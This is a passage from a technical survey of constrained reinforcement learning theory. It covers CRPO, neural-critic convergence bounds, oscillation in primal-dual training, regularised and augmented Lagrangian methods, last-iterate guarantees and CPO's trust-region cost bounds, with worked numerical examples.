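Suppose a single decision offers "go", with reward 1 and cost 1, and "stop", with reward 0 and cost 0. The expected cost must be at most 0.5, the tolerance η is 0.05 and the step size α is 0.1. Starting from a probability of 0.5 for "go", three reward steps raise it to 0.525, 0.550 and 0.574. The last value exceeds 0.55, the limit plus the tolerance, so a cost step returns the probability to 0.550, just inside the tolerance. The method then alternates between these two policies, and almost every candidate has a cost of 0.55, which is 0.05 over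 the limit.

The ratio of cost steps to reward steps acts as an implicit multiplier. In the example, the ratio is one to one, and the optimal multiplier is λ = 1. If "go" earned 3 instead, each reward step would be three times as long, so the method would need about three cost steps per reward step, and the optimal multiplier would be 3.

The convergence proof tracks the divergence from an optimal policy π⋆ to the current policy. Apart from error terms, a reward step reduces this divergence in proportion to V_r⋆ − V_r(θ_t), and a cost step reduces it in proportion to V_c(θ_t) − V_c(π⋆). Since π⋆ satisfies the constraint, the reduction from each cost step is at least of order η. The divergence cannot fall below zero, so the number of cost steps is limited unless the candidates achieve higher reward than π⋆. If η is large enough, either at least half of the iterations produce candidates, whose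 average reward shortfall relative to π⋆ is small, or the candidates are on average at least as good as π⋆. The proof does not assume strong duality or a Slater margin.

For a tabular softmax, Xu, Liang and Lan prove that both the loss of reward and the violation are at most of order

√(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T)

with high probability, and η has to be of the same order. With 1,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, this expression is 1,000/√T, so it takes a million iterations to reach 1. Each iteration also needs a number of critic steps roughly proportional to T, which makes about 1/ε⁴ critic steps in total for an error of ε. Unlike the tabular bound of Ding and colleagues, this one grows with the number of state-action pairs.

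The constraint guarantee is stronger than a bound on the average over all iterates. Every candidate passed the cost test individually, so a safe candidate cannot offset an unsafe one, and only errors in the cost estimate can let a worse policy through. The reward bound, however, is still an average over the candidates. Xu, Liang and Lan present their 1/√T rate for the violation as an improvement on the T^(-1/4) rate that Ding and colleagues proved for function approximation in 2020, but the later analysis by Ding and colleagues also reaches 1/√T.

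In simulations of balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, CRPO kept costs close to their limits. A primal-dual method with a tuned step size tended to enforce the limits too strongly or too weakly, and ended with less reward. One likely reason is that a multiplier takes time to fall after the cost has returned to its limit, whereas CRPO immediately switches back to improving reward. The policies had two hidden layers of 128 units and used TRPO updates, so the neural theorem did not cover them.

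### How the neural bound depends on width

For neural policies and critics, the main text of *CRPO* bounds the loss and the violation by terms of order 1/((1−γ)√T) and m^(-1/8)/(1−γ)^2.5, apart from logarithms. The proof in the appendix gives a larger first term:

m / ((1−γ) √T) + m^(-1/8) / (1−γ)^2.5.

The extra factor m comes from the curvature of the log-policy. Each update moves the parameter vector τW by α times the critic's entire weight vector, whose squared length grows in proportion to m. For a fixed number of updates, a wider network therefore makes the first term larger.

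If we then choose the width m to balance the two terms, m grows like T^(4/9) and the error falls only like T^(-1/18). An error of ε therefore needs a width of order ε^-8 and about ε^-18 updates. At ε = 0.1, ignoring other constants, the width is 10^8 and the number of updates is 10^18, compared with the 100 updates the main text suggests. A smaller step size of order 1/√(mT) would improve the rate to T^(-1/10). The second term also depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it falls to 1 only at a width of 10^40.

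The proof also has a gap in its treatment of cost steps. A cost step subtracts the critic's weights while τ still grows, so the new weights are no longer an average of two points in the ball. If half of the steps reduce cost, as in the example above, the contributions of the initial weights largely cancel, and W ends up order √m away from W⁰, where the linearisation may fail. Training the cost critic on −c and adding its weights would keep W in the ball. The proof also treats log π as smooth in the weights, which is false for ReLU networks.

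Several assumptions replace the transfer error and the critic's approximation error. The action values of every policy must belong to a class of infinitely wide networks. The appendix also requires a bound on how much more often π⋆ visits any part of the state-action space than the current policy does, and describes this as no loss of generality. The bound can be very large if the current policy almost never takes an action that π⋆ takes. Finally, the probability distribution of the features must not concentrate near any hyperplane through the origin. This excludes every problem with finitely many state-action pairs, because a single pair with positive probability violates the condition.

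### Deep critics on a continuing trajectory

Satheesh and colleagues keep the multiplier and use neural networks only for the critics, which can have any fixed number of layers. The policy can come from any class that satisfies the assumptions of the natural-gradient proofs, including Fisher non-degeneracy. The agent learns from one continuing trajectory, and reward and cost are long-run averages per step. The method uses multilevel Monte Carlo to correct for the dependence between successive samples, as the linear-critic method of Xu, Ganesh and colleagues does, and doesn't require knowing the mixing time.

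Over T steps, the average loss of reward and the average signed violation are both at most of order

T^(-1/4) + m^(-1/4) + √ε_bias + √ε_app,

apart from logarithms. The transfer error ε_bias and the critic's approximation error ε_app remain from the linear-critic bound, but ε_app now refers to the linearised network. A width of order T makes the second term as small as the first.

The rate T^(-1/4) comes from a tradeoff between the number of policy updates, K, and the number of critic steps per update, H, since KH is roughly T. The primal-dual updates contribute an error of order 1/√K, and the critic adds one of order 1/√H. The best compromise is K = H = √T, which makes both errors of order T^(-1/4). With T = 10^8, the agent makes 10,000 updates with 10,000 critic steps each, and both errors are about 0.01.

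A linear critic does not require this compromise, because most of its error is random noise that averages out over many policy updates. Its bias, the part that doesn't average out, falls much faster. The projection in the NTK analysis can turn this noise into bias. Suppose the correct value of a weight is 1, the ball ends at 1, and noisy training gives 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The mean is correct before the projection, but the projection moves 1.1 to 1, which lowers the mean to 0.95. The available bound on the bias of a neural critic is therefore no better than the bound on its total error.

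### Randomising the length of critic training

*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* improves the rate to T^(-1/2) by applying the multilevel idea a second time. The inner level randomises the length of each trajectory, as before, and the outer level randomises the number of critic training steps.

The method always trains the critic for a short base run of H_0 steps. It also draws a level j with probability 2^(-j). If a run of 2^j·H_0 steps is within a set maximum, the method carries it out and adds

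2^j × (critic after 2^j·H_0 steps − critic after 2^(j−1)·H_0 steps)

to the result of the base run. In expectation, the factor 2^j cancels the probability, and the differences telescope, leaving the expected result of the longest permitted run. For T = 10^6 and a maximum of one million steps, the formula for H_0 gives 56. The longest run then has 917,504 steps, but the mean length is only 784.

Again, the rare long runs make individual estimates noisier. This does little harm because the convergence bound multiplies the critic's mean squared error, but not its bias, by a small step size. The bias must therefore be very small, but the mean squared error can be of constant size. Since most critic runs are short, almost the whole sample budget can go into policy updates.

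The T^(-1/2) rate omits large logarithmic factors. With T = 10^6 and all unspecified constants set to one, each policy update uses about 18,500 steps of experience on average, most of them for the critic. This count excludes the computation needed for the network, whose width must be of order T. A network of width 10^6 has 10^12 weights between two consecutive hidden layers alone.

The table compares the three neural results, omitting logarithms, constants and factors of 1−γ. T counts policy updates for CRPO and steps of experience for the other two methods.

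| | CRPO | Satheesh and colleagues | Hierarchical multilevel Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is neural | Policy and critics, one hidden layer | Critics, several layers | Critics, several layers |
| Part that shrinks with T | m·T^(-1/2) | T^(-1/4) | T^(-1/2) |
| Part that shrinks with width | m^(-1/8) | m^(-1/4) | m^(-1/2) |
| Width for an error of ε | ε^-8 | ε^-4 | ε^-2 |
| Part that remains | None, if the network class contains all action values | √ε_bias + √ε_app | √ε_bias + √ε_app |

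The single-loop deep actor-critic method of Wang, Liu and Lin also relies on NTK analysis for its critics, but guarantees only approximate stationary points.

### Conditions hidden in the critic bounds

The bounds for deep critics also depend on a constant that the rates leave out. Satheesh and colleagues bound the critic's mean squared error by an expression containing 1/λ_min², where λ_min > 0 is the least curvature of the linearised critic problem in the relevant directions. (They call this constant λ, but here λ denotes the multiplier.) The gradient features have bounded length, so if they are also linearly independent for all state-action pairs, as we would expect in a very wide network, some direction must have curvature of order 1/(|S||A|) or less, and 1/λ_min is at least proportional to the number of pairs. With continuous states, λ_min can approach zero as the network becomes wider.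 The critic's step size also depends on λ_min, so a user would have to know λ_min or find a suitable step size by trial and error.

The July 2026 proof of the T^(-1/2) rate makes a stronger assumption in its appendix, that the matrix of the linearised critic problem has full rank. The theorem covers only finite state and action spaces, and the rank can hardly exceed the number of state-action pairs. Since the matrix has about one row per critic weight, the assumption fails once the critic has clearly more weights than there are pairs. With a width of order T, this happens in all but enormous problems. Satheesh and colleagues avoid the assumption by using the curvature bound only in directions that the matrix does not map to zero, and a similar argument might repair the newer proof.

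### Assumptions on the policy

Neither of the two deep-critic theorems covers overparameterised policies. Satheesh and colleagues expect ε_bias to be negligible for the neural policies common in deep reinforcement learning, but their theorem also assumes Fisher non-degeneracy, which fails for networks with redundant weights. Even for a tabular softmax with its redundant parameters removed, *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo* verifies this condition only if all action probabilities and state frequencies stay above a positive constant. This requirement again rules out policies that approach a deterministic optimum.

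Both theorems also require a bounded score function, ∇log π_θ(a|s). Satheesh and colleagues list Gaussian policies with bounded covariance as an example, but these meet the requirement only if the actions are also bounded. Softmax networks need bounded weights to meet it, which standard training does not enforce.

CRPO uses the critic's weights as the update direction, so it doesn't need to assume Fisher non-degeneracy. It is therefore the only one of the three whose theorem is designed for a wide neural policy, although the problems in its proof weaken that result.

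### Does NTK theory describe deep reinforcement learning?

The most important limitation is that the features ∇f(x; W⁰) stay almost fixed. Satheesh and colleagues motivate neural critics by their ability to form complex nonlinear features, which linear critics lack, but their proof keeps the critic close to a linear function of random features. It shows that a wide network can learn as reliably as a linear critic with very many features, but does not explain why a network that learns its own features might do better. Practical implementations also use much narrower networks and don't normally project the weights back towards their initial values.

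Reinforcement learning puts further strain on the theory because the data and the targets change during training. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extend the theory to this situation for deep Q-learning, an unconstrained method that trains a network to predict the value of each action. They consider infinitely wide ReLU networks in deterministic environments. The kernel Θ(x, x') is the inner product of the gradient features at x and x', and it measures how much training on x' changes the prediction at x. If y contains the current targets for a batch X, the prediction after training on this batch for a time t is

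Q_t(x) = Q_0(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−tΘ(X, X))) (Q_0(X) − y).

The errors on the batch decay exponentially, and the kernel determines how the correction spreads to other inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that if the network is infinitely wide, the kernel stays constant over a finite training period even as the batches change.

An experiment tested the formula in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key and unlock a door, using the closed-form solution in place of the network. The loss rose whenever new data arrived and then quickly fell to near zero. This shows that the idealised dynamics are stable under changing data, but not that a network of ordinary width follows them.

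A second experiment did train ordinary Q-networks. An optimisation solver used the kernel formula to search for state-action pairs with high predicted values and added them to the training data. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, the average score of standard deep Q-learning was 0.10 with the solver and 0.0 without it. For a variant that samples actions with softmax probabilities, the scores were 1.02 and 0.74. These gains suggest that the kernel's predictions can help train a real network, but the extra data could also explain them, even if the kernel described the network poorly. The solver supplied valid state-action pairs that the agent might not have reached on its own, and St-Arnaud and colleagues compared it only with training without a solver.

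## Guarantees for the final policy

The average-iterate bounds of primal-dual methods say little about the last network, because training tends to circle the solution instead of settling on it.

### Why primal-dual training oscillates

In the earlier example, the single decision is between "go", with reward 1 and cost 1, and "stop", with reward 0 and cost 0, under a cost limit of 0.5. If p is the probability of "go", the Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.5), and the solution is p = 0.5 with λ = 1. Each step of a gradient method with step size η changes p by η(1 − λ) and λ by η(p − 0.5). When p is above 0.5, λ rises, but p starts to fall only once λ exceeds 1. When p returns to 0.5, λ is still above 1, so p keeps falling.

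The pair (p, λ) therefore circles the solution. If both variables move at once, each update multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², so the circle widens until p or λ reaches the end of its range. At η = 0.1, one turn takes about 63 updates and widens the circle by about 37 per cent. Lu and colleagues found that the natural-gradient method of Ding and colleagues similarly kept oscillating in a constrained problem with two actions.

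The dynamics are worse in the tied two-state process with reward p², cost p and limit 0.5, which has a duality gap. At λ = 1, its Lagrangian equals 0.25 + (p − 0.5)², so the solution p = 0.5 is a minimum. With λ fixed at 1, gradient ascent moves p from 0.51 towards 1 and from 0.49 towards 0. When λ is also updated, small deviations from the solution still grow for every ratio of the policy and multiplier step sizes. With small, equal steps and exact gradients, a run from p = 0.51 and λ = 1 goes to p = 1 and then, as λ rises past 2, to p = 0. Then λ falls to zero, the policy gradient vanishes, and training ends at the policy with the lowest reward.

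### Mixtures of past policies

An average-iterate bound does apply to a random mixture of the stored policies, but storing them all is an obstacle. The earlier softmax example at γ = 0.9 has 490,000 updates. A network with 10 million weights takes about 40 megabytes, so storing one for each update would take about 20 terabytes.

A mixture can also achieve a higher reward than any feasible policy in the class. In the tied process, the mixture achieves a reward of 0.5 while staying within the limit, twice the reward of the best feasible policy. No theorem could therefore guarantee that the final policy matches the mixture's reward without enlarging the class.

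Averaging the network weights is not a substitute for averaging the policies. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the function. The original and swapped weights average to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If x is the logit of "go", both original networks almost always go when x is large, but the averaged network goes with probability 1/2. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, the theory concerns averages of policies, not parameters, and finding a compact network for the average policy is itself a hard problem.

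### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

One remedy adds an entropy bonus τH(π) to the reward, where H(π) is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a_t|s_t). The bonus favours random policies. In the go-or-stop problem, the plain Lagrangian has the maximiser p = 1 for λ < 1 and p = 0 for λ > 1. With the bonus, the maximiser is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ−1)/τ)),

which falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Each multiplier now has exactly one best policy, and every p between 0 and 1 is the best policy for some multiplier. If the limit were 0.2, for example, λ = 1.14 would give p = 0.2 at τ = 0.1.

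*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022) proved the general version for tabular softmax policies. The Lagrangian has a unique maximiser for each λ, so the dual function D is differentiable, and its derivative is b minus the maximiser's cost. An algorithm can then run gradient descent on D and deploy the maximiser for the final λ.

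A small τ makes this harder. At τ = 0.01, the maximiser in the example drops from 0.9 to 0.1 as λ rises from 0.978 to 1.022, so the steps on λ have to be small. A large τ distorts the objective, since the bonus can reach τ log|A|/(1−γ). With four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1.4 at τ = 0.01.

The result of Ying and colleagues also depends on coverage, the assumption that every state has a positive starting probability. A robot that always starts at its charging station violates this assumption. Even when coverage holds, the constants can be very large. For one constraint, four actions, 10,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, their bound on how fast the derivative of D can change is about 5 × 10^12/τ. The October 2026 analysis by Lu and colleagues gives 10^6/τ without assuming coverage. They bound how far each state's action probabilities can move when λ changes, so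 their result doesn't depend on how often the agent visits the state.

Adding entropy does not remove the problems caused by a restricted policy class. In the tied process with τ = 0.1, the Lagrangian still curves upwards at p = 0.5, so the solution does not maximise it for any λ. At some value of λ, two different policies are equally good.

A second remedy adds (τ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian, which the multiplier minimises. The update becomes

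λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(V_c(θ) − b)),

so λ decays slightly at every step. In the go-or-stop problem, this damps the circling if η is smaller than τ, but training now settles at p = 0.5 + τ, which exceeds the limit by τ. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the distance from this point halves about every 1,540 updates. Reducing both numbers tenfold cuts the violation to 0.01 but lengthens the halving time to about 154,000 updates. Tightening the limit in advance can offset the violation.

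### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian penalises the squared violation as well as the violation itself. With a penalty coefficient c (a number here, not the cost function), it is

L_c(θ, λ) = V_r(θ) − (1/2c) · [ max(0, λ + c(V_c(θ) − b))² − λ² ].

Near the limit, when λ is positive, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus (c/2)(V_c(θ) − b)². In the tied process at λ = 1, it is therefore

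0.25 + (1 − c/2)(p − 0.5)².

For c > 2, the coefficient is negative and p = 0.5 becomes the global maximum over p between 0 and 1, so the penalty removes the duality gap in this example.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, alternate between approximately maximising L_c over policies and updating

λ ← λ + (c/2) · max(V_c(θ) − b, −λ/c).

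The multiplier can fall by at most half in one update, however safe the policy is, which limits overshooting. Starting from λ = 0 with c = 10, exact maximisation in the tied process gives p = 0.625, 0.547, 0.518 and then 0.507.

Each subproblem remains nonconcave in θ, but its gradient is easy to compute:

∇L_c = ∇V_r − max(0, λ + c(V_c − b)) ∇V_c.

This is the usual policy gradient with a multiplier that changes immediately when the constraint is violated, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can perform the updates. A very large c makes the subproblem ill-conditioned because the penalty term dominates the reward near the limit.

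The convergence proof rewrites the problem over all occupancy measures, where the augmented Lagrangian is concave, and does not cover the tied process. If the solver gets within a constant multiple of 1/t² of the maximum at each iteration t, the final policy's reward loss and constraint violation are at most order ε after O(1/ε²) iterations. Tabular and log-linear policies need O(1/ε⁶) gradient evaluations, including those used to solve the subproblems, or 10^12 at ε = 0.01 if we ignore constants.

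### Policies that depend on the multiplier

State augmentation makes use of the oscillation by giving the policy the current multiplier as an input. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train the policy on randomly drawn multipliers and update λ only after deployment. The multiplier then records how far the agent is behind on its constraint. In the tied process, this policy would choose p = 1 when λ < 1 and p = 0 when λ > 1, and over many episodes it would match the mixture's average reward of 0.5.

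An augmented policy already contains both behaviours, so it can switch between them at once. Ordinary primal-dual training switches more slowly because it has to relearn the right behaviour each time. In the patrol task described earlier, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 training runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, and the agent fell further behind on its constraint in the meantime.

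The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so the method suits a patrol robot better than a system that must meet its limit in expectation in every episode.

### Gradient domination

C-PG is a primal-dual method that Montenegro and colleagues proposed in 2024 and extended in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It regularises only the multiplier and uses ordinary policy gradients. To reach a global optimum, it needs gradient domination: there are numbers α > 0, β ≥ 0 and ψ between 1 and 2 such that

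‖∇L(θ, λ)‖^ψ ≥ α · ( max_θ' L(θ', λ) − L(θ, λ) ) − β

for every θ and every permitted λ. If β = 0, every stationary point of the Lagrangian is a global maximum. Otherwise, a stationary point can fall short of the maximum by up to β/α, and this error remains in the guarantee.

The tied process fails this test because, at λ = 0 and p = 0, the gradient is zero although the value is 1 below its maximum. β/α must therefore be at least 1, which is the whole range of the reward. C-PG also assumes that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, which implies a zero duality gap.

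The 2025 paper lists tabular softmax policies as a case with β = 0 and ψ = 1, but no single α works for all parameters. For example, in a single decision with rewards 1 and 0 and one adjustable logit, if the better action has probability p, the gradient is p(1−p) and the loss is 1−p. Their ratio is p, which approaches zero as the policy concentrates on the worse action. Bounding the logits avoids this, but the convergence rate then depends on the bound.

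For general policies, the paper derives gradient domination from Fisher non-degeneracy and a small transfer error. If the Fisher eigenvalues are at least σ_F and the norm of ∇log π_θ is at most G, the argument gives ψ = 1, α = σ_F/G and β/α = √ε_bias/(1−γ). The paper prints α as G/σ_F, which would wrongly make the condition stronger as the Fisher matrix became more degenerate.

As in the average-reward bounds, the transfer error has to stay small for every permitted multiplier λ. Here the permitted range grows like 1/τ, so λ can be as large as 10,000 for a single constraint when γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01.

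With exact gradients, the step sizes in the theorem turn C-PG into a penalty method. The multiplier's step size is 1/τ, so each update sets λ to max(0, V_c − b)/τ regardless of its previous value, which removes the oscillation. The policy update is then gradient ascent on V_r minus the squared violation divided by 2τ. For ψ = 1, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶, up to a logarithmic factor, with gradients estimated from samples.

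The extension to deterministic policies applies when a designer trains with random noise and switches it off for deployment. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of k action dimensions, switching it off changes each expected cost by at most Λσ√k, where Λ measures how sensitive the expected cost is to the actions. With Λ = 10, σ = 0.05 and two dimensions, the bound is about 0.7. In a deterministic environment, a cost that jumps at a collision may have no finite Λ, because a tiny change in steering can decide whether a robot hits an obstacle.

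### Regularised natural gradients

Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, regularise both the policy and the multiplier and update the policy with natural gradients. Their proof tracks the sum of the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence and half the multiplier's squared error, both measured from the solution of the regularised problem. Each update multiplies this sum by 1 − ητ and adds errors of order η√ε_bias and η². The sum therefore settles at about √ε_bias/τ + η/τ.

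The reward loss and constraint violation are on the order of the square root of this sum, plus a bias of order τ from the regularisation. The best choice of τ is about ε_bias^(1/6), which gives a final error of the same order. The guarantee for the final policy is therefore much more sensitive to an imperfect policy class than the average-iterate bounds are. Ignoring constants, a transfer error of ε_bias = 0.0001 gives a final error of about 0.2, compared with √ε_bias = 0.01 in the average-iterate bounds.

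If ε_bias is at most of order ε⁶, the method needs about 1/ε⁴ samples. The printed number of updates, 2/(ε²τ²), is missing a factor of about log(1/ε). Without that factor, the initial error shrinks only by a factor of e², however small ε is.

The entropy bonus adds noise to the gradient estimate because −log π(a|s) is unbounded for rare actions. Mondal and Aggarwal control this noise by averaging the estimate over all actions in a sampled state. The agent must run a separate trajectory for each action from that state, which is practical in a simulator if there are few actions.

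These methods rely on the policy's randomness or on suitable starting states for exploration. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combines the same two regularisers with an optimistic critic, which overestimates values where data is scarce and so draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions. For tabular problems, this reduces the number of episodes needed from about 1/ε¹⁴ in earlier work to 1/ε⁶. For larger problems, the critic can come from a general function class, but the policy is log-linear, with features that only have to represent differences between actions in the same state.

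### Following a slowly moving target

The October 2026 method of Lu and colleagues starts from gradient descent on the entropy-regularised dual. A dual error of Δ allows errors of order √(Δ/τ) in reward and constraint, so a nearly optimal dual value is weak evidence of a good policy. With τ of order ε, the dual error must fall to order ε³ to bring these errors down to order ε. This takes about 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations if the algorithm accurately maximises the Lagrangian for each multiplier λ. Regularising λ as well makes the dual strongly convex and reduces the number to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

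If the multiplier changes slowly, the previous policy is already close to the new maximiser, so the method can take just K natural-gradient steps before each multiplier update instead of maximising accurately. Close to the maximiser, each step roughly squares the error in the log-probabilities and multiplies the result by γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this factor is 99, so a step reduces the error only if it is already below about 0.01. An initial run with the multiplier fixed at its first value brings the error below this threshold.

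The algorithm takes about ε^−(2+3/2^K) gradient evaluations in total. Setting K = 1 gives an ordinary primal-dual method with one policy step per multiplier step, which takes about ε^−3.5 evaluations, or 10 million at ε = 0.01. With K = 2, the total falls to ε^−2.75, or about 316,000 at the same ε. At the end, the algorithm trains a policy for the final multiplier, and the guarantee applies to that policy.

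The same rate holds for log-linear policies. At each step, the algorithm fits a linear function of the policy's features to the action values on a fixed set of state-action pairs. With d features, d(d+1)/2 well-chosen pairs (5,050 for 100 features) are enough to keep the fitting error on all other pairs within a factor of order √d of the best possible error. Because the pairs depend only on the features, the proof requires no assumption about which states the agent visits.

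### Comparing the theorems

The table lists the leading power of ε for a reward loss and violation of order ε, without logarithms and constants.

| Method | Policy class | Amount of work | Approximation error | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PG, 2024 | General | ε^−7 samples | Remains in the bound | Saddle point, gradient domination |
| C-PG, 2025 | General | ε^−2 exact updates or ε^−6 samples | Remains in the bound | Saddle point, gradient domination |
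| Mondal and Aggarwal | General, finitely many actions | ε^−4 samples | ε_bias of order ε⁶ | One constraint, Slater, Fisher non-degeneracy |
| Augmented Lagrangian, May 2026 | Tabular or log-linear | ε^−6 gradient evaluations | ε_bias of order ε^16 | Coverage |
| Tran and colleagues, September 2026 | Log-linear | ε^−6 episodes in the tabular case | Remains in the bound | Slater, optimistic critic |
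| Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | Log-linear | ε^−3.5 gradient evaluations | ε_bias of order ε⁴ | Slater |

Mondal and Aggarwal cite the 2024 rate for C-PG. A gradient evaluation assumes accurate values, which may take many samples to estimate, so the method with the smallest exponent does not necessarily need the least data.

The requirements on ε_bias are not directly comparable either. Lu and colleagues describe their dependence on it as tighter than in earlier work, but they define it as the largest absolute error over all state-action pairs. Mondal and Aggarwal define it as a mean squared error over the pairs that the regularised optimal policy visits. At ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, their condition allows a typical error of 0.001, whereas the October 2026 theorem allows at most 0.0001 on every pair.

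### Do any of these results cover neural policies?

None of the theorems in the table comes with a proof that its conditions hold for an ordinary overparameterised policy network. Three of the six rows cover only tabular or log-linear policies. The augmented Lagrangian paper of Lu and colleagues uses nonlinear policies only in its experiments, and the October 2026 paper leaves general function approximation to future work.

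Mondal and Aggarwal allow neural policies in principle. They note that networks with bounded parameters can have the bounded, smooth score function that the proof needs, and that ε_bias is small for some wide networks. But the proof also requires Fisher non-degeneracy, which fails for networks with redundant weights. Lu and colleagues point out that it fails even for log-linear policies. Mondal and Aggarwal suggest keeping softmax parameters within a finite range, but their algorithm does not enforce this.

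C-PG requires gradient domination instead, which a network with redundant weights could satisfy. But its sufficient condition for general policies is again Fisher non-degeneracy, and proving gradient domination directly would require ruling out poor stationary points of the Lagrangian for every permitted multiplier. The last-iterate results under hidden convexity also come without verification that neural policies meet their conditions.

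## Constraint satisfaction during training

A guarantee for the final policy still allows every earlier policy to exceed the limit. An agent that learns on a real system needs a bound on the cost of each new policy before running it, but its data come from older policies. Methods for safe training differ mainly in how they use these data to bound the new policy's cost.

### Predicting the cost of a new policy

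Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, which limits the violation at each update for any policy class, including neural networks. By the performance difference lemma, the cost of a new policy π' exceeds that of the old policy π by the expected cost advantage, divided by 1−γ. The expectation is over the states that π' visits, for which the agent has no data. CPO therefore uses the states that π visits, which gives the surrogate cost

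C_π(π') = V_c(π) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_c(s, a) ],

where the states s come from the old policy and the actions a from the new one.

In the two-state process with cost p1·p2 and limit 0.2, the surrogate for a new policy (q1, q2) is q1·p2 + p1·q2 − p1·p2. It differs from the true cost q1·q2 by (q1 − p1)(q2 − p2). A step from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.45) has a surrogate cost of 0.2 and a true cost of 0.2025. A step from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) has a surrogate cost of 0.17 but a true cost of 0.81. In the second case, the old policy reaches B in one episode out of ten, so the surrogate gives little weight to what the new policy does there.

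To bound this error, let ε_c be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage under π'. Exchanging one state distribution for the other changes the expectation by at most ε_c times the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Achiam and colleagues prove that this sum is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average of D_TV(s) over the states that π visits, where D_TV(s) is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities in state s. Hence

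V_c(π') ≤ C_π(π') + 2γ ε_c/(1−γ)² · E[ D_TV(s) ].

Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(KL/2), converts this into a bound in terms of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence D̄ between the policies:

V_c(π') ≤ C_π(π') + √(2D̄) · γ ε_c/(1−γ)².

The same argument gives a lower bound on the new policy's reward.

### The ideal update and the implemented one

An ideal update would maximise the lower bound on reward while keeping the upper bound on cost within the limit b. If the old policy is feasible, it satisfies this constraint, so the problem always has a solution. Every new policy is then feasible and reward never falls.

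Achiam and colleagues warn that the steps might be small when γ is close to 1, but there may be no steps at all. Suppose the penalty on divergence has a fixed coefficient that is valid for every candidate policy, and that the candidates can take any action. The coefficient must then allow for the largest absolute reward advantage, A_max. A change with average D_TV of D raises the expected advantage by at most 2·A_max·D, but the penalty is at least 2·A_max·D·γ/(1−γ). For γ above 1/2 the penalty is always larger, so the update never leaves the current policy. Recomputing the coefficient for each candidate avoids this, but it requires computing a maximum over all states each time.

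CPO drops the penalties and limits the divergence instead:

maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ] subject to C_π(π') ≤ b and D̄ ≤ δ.

The region D̄ ≤ δ is called the trust region. The new policy can now violate the limit, but by no more than √(2δ)·γ ε_c/(1−γ)². At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400 times ε_c. If costs lie between 0 and 1, no discounted cost can exceed 100, so for b = 25 the bound is informative only if ε_c is below about 0.054. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor multiplying ε_c to about 5,600. Reducing this factor to 1 at γ = 0.99 would require a δ of about 5 × 10^-9.

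The bound is loose partly because a limit on the average divergence allows the policy to change completely in rarely visited states. If D_TV were at most D in every state, ε_c would be at most 2D times the largest cost advantage, and the worst-case violation would shrink like D². The error in the two-state example also shrinks like D² because it is a product of two changes.

For a network with thousands of weights, even the trust-region problem is too expensive to solve directly. CPO approximates it around the current weights θ_k. With Δ for the change in weights and g_r and g_c for the gradients of V_r and V_c, the problem becomes

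maximise g_r · Δ subject to V_c(θ_k) − b + g_c · Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ · HΔ ≤ δ.

H is the Fisher information matrix, which CPO assumes to be invertible. This problem is convex in Δ, and when the trust region limits the step, its solution is

Δ = (1/ν) H⁻¹ (g_r − λ g_c),

where ν is the multiplier of the trust region. The step is thus a natural gradient of the Lagrangian, as in NPG-PD, but CPO computes λ from scratch at every update. The multiplier therefore cannot lag behind the policy. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled surrogate constraint holds.

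Sometimes no step in the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint. The largest reduction in linearised cost is √(2δ g_c·H⁻¹g_c), and if the violation is larger, CPO ignores the reward and takes the recovery step

Δ = −√(2δ / (g_c·H⁻¹g_c)) · H⁻¹g_c.

In the go-or-stop problem with one adjustable logit, a limit of 0.4 and a current probability of 0.5 for "go", the violation is 0.1. With δ = 0.01, one step can reduce the linearised cost by only about 0.07, so it cannot satisfy the linearised constraint. The recovery step lowers the probability to about 0.43, and an ordinary update can then remove the remaining violation of 0.03. An infeasible stationary point has no recovery direction, because g_c = 0 there.

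The guarantee weakens with each approximation:

| Version | What it assumes | Bound on the new policy's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal update | Exact expectations, valid coefficients, feasible old policy | b |
| Trust-region update | Exact expectations, exact solution | b + √(2δ)·γ ε_c/(1−γ)² |
| Implemented update | Sampled data, linear and quadratic approximations | None |

To compensate, Achiam and colleagues usually added a safety margin to the cost, a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. In their tests, this removed almost all of the remaining violation. On the more complex robots, they also had to give less weight to distant costs when estimating advantages, because the cost gradient was otherwise much too large and led to unsafe steps.

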